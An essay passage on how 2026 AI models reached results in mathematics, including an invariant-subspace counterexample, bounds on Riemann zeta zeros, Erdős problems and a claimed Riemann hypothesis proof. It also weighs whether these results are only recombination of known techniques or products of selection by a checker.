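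Both constructions build a transformation T out of blocks. OpenAI's keeps the blocks apart with projections that commute with T. A projection P maps the space onto a smaller part of it. If P commutes with T, then T(Px) = P(Tx), so T sends every vector in that part to a vector in the same part, which makes the part an invariant subspace. Such a subspace was acceptable for OpenAI's purpose but ruled out this method for the harder problem. Claude's construction instead links copies of the same block with small perturbations.

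The model borrowed the design and replaced the element that stood in the way. It's hard to see how it could have done this with only a sense of what answers look like, because the change had to remove one particular obstacle without creating another, and the paper had to prove that no invariant subspace remained.

### How the newer models work

The Lample–Charton model wrote its answer directly, usually in a few dozen symbols, and could not try an approach and reconsider. The newer models write out intermediate steps and build on them. One example concerns the Riemann hypothesis, which says that the nontrivial zeros of the zeta function all lie on one line. Mathematicians had proved this for at least 41.6 percent of the zeros. Anthropic reported in August 2026 that Claude had raised the figure to 67.2 percent, using two sessions and 31 million tokens of output. GPT-6 Astra worked for about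 15 hours on each of the two Erdős problems it solved in the benchmark run, with access to a computer algebra system and a collection of papers.

The 2019 network learned to reproduce stored solutions. Developers now also reward models for reaching answers that pass a check, as DeepSeek did with R1. Alfarano and colleagues tried a small version of this on their Lyapunov network by adding its own verified guesses to the training data. A thousand guesses raised its success rate on random polynomial systems of up to five equations from 9.6 to 11.9 percent. Five thousand brought no further gain, and the network's score on one set of easier systems fell from 84 to 72 percent. The guesses helped, but they were also another narrow set of problems for the network to adapt to.

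An attempt on an Erdős problem is a separate investigation that may follow a different idea. The 2019 system already used up to 50 candidates, but they all came from a single search and often differed only in a coefficient.

### Recombination, selection and open-ended work

Davis wrote in 2019 that the success of the Lample–Charton model was no evidence about high-level reasoning. The model's failures on constants and short sums support his view of it. Someone could extend this view to the models of 2026 by arguing that they only recombine known techniques.

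There is plenty of evidence that AI systems recombine existing work. Chandra and colleagues describe their physics problems as "turn-the-crank" research that extends an existing result by known methods. Claude's bound on the zeta zeros combined two recent lines of work with a paper from 2000, and its counterexample started from OpenAI's blocks. Borrowing can also be hard to detect. In Silicon Reckoner's *The Future of Math Research in the Age of AI*, a mathematician describes suspecting that two AI-generated solutions relied on a known result only because they were so alike, and then having to trace the source without help from either solution.

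But recombining techniques is different from copying answers, and it is how people do most mathematics. Two techniques fit together only under certain conditions, and whoever combines them has to respect those conditions in a case that neither source covers. The Lample–Charton model often failed at a far simpler combination, integrating the sum of two functions that it could integrate separately. If the new proofs recombine known techniques, we should consider them less original, but that is no reason to think that the models lack the rules.

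The other obvious reply is that a checker picks out the successes. *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Tsoukalas, Horváth and colleagues, 2026) reports that an agent writing Lean proofs resolved 9 of 353 open Erdős problems and failed on the other 344. Epoch AI points out that AI companies have disclosed little about how they got their most impressive results, so we don't know how many failures those involved.

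Selection certainly affects which results become famous. It explains less about how the models reach them, because a checker can only accept a proof that a model has written, and models don't write long proofs by luck. GPT-6 Astra also solved some of the Erdős problems too regularly for luck, including one in all six attempts and another in all four. In the physics test, each agent ran once and submitted its answer without any feedback from the graders, yet Astra was right on all but one problem.

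The remaining objection is that in all these tests a person has already chosen the question, and an answer can be checked. Chandra and colleagues stress that a calculation with a verifiable answer comes late in physics research, after someone has built a theory and asked a good question about it. In their experience, agents are poor at switching to a related, easier problem when the original is too hard, and when asked to propose new problems, they dwell on details that people find uninteresting. Chandra and colleagues did not measure any of this and say that others may have had different experiences. They also note that by October 2026 agents had produced notable breakthroughs in mathematics but none in theoretical physics.

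*No, AI Doesn't Mean the End of Mathematics*, published on Schneier on Security in August 2026, said that AI models had not yet developed "conceptually new theories or structures" and predicted that this would change, probably soon. Three months later Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic and Harvard, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had worked out with Claude. *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He's Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude* (Dupré, 2026) reported that the proof runs to more than 250,000 pages and that Alpöge had released the Lean code but no written paper. A computer can confirm that every step follows, but someone would have to read the proof for its ideas to find out whether it contains a new theory, and few people could read that much without a machine's help.
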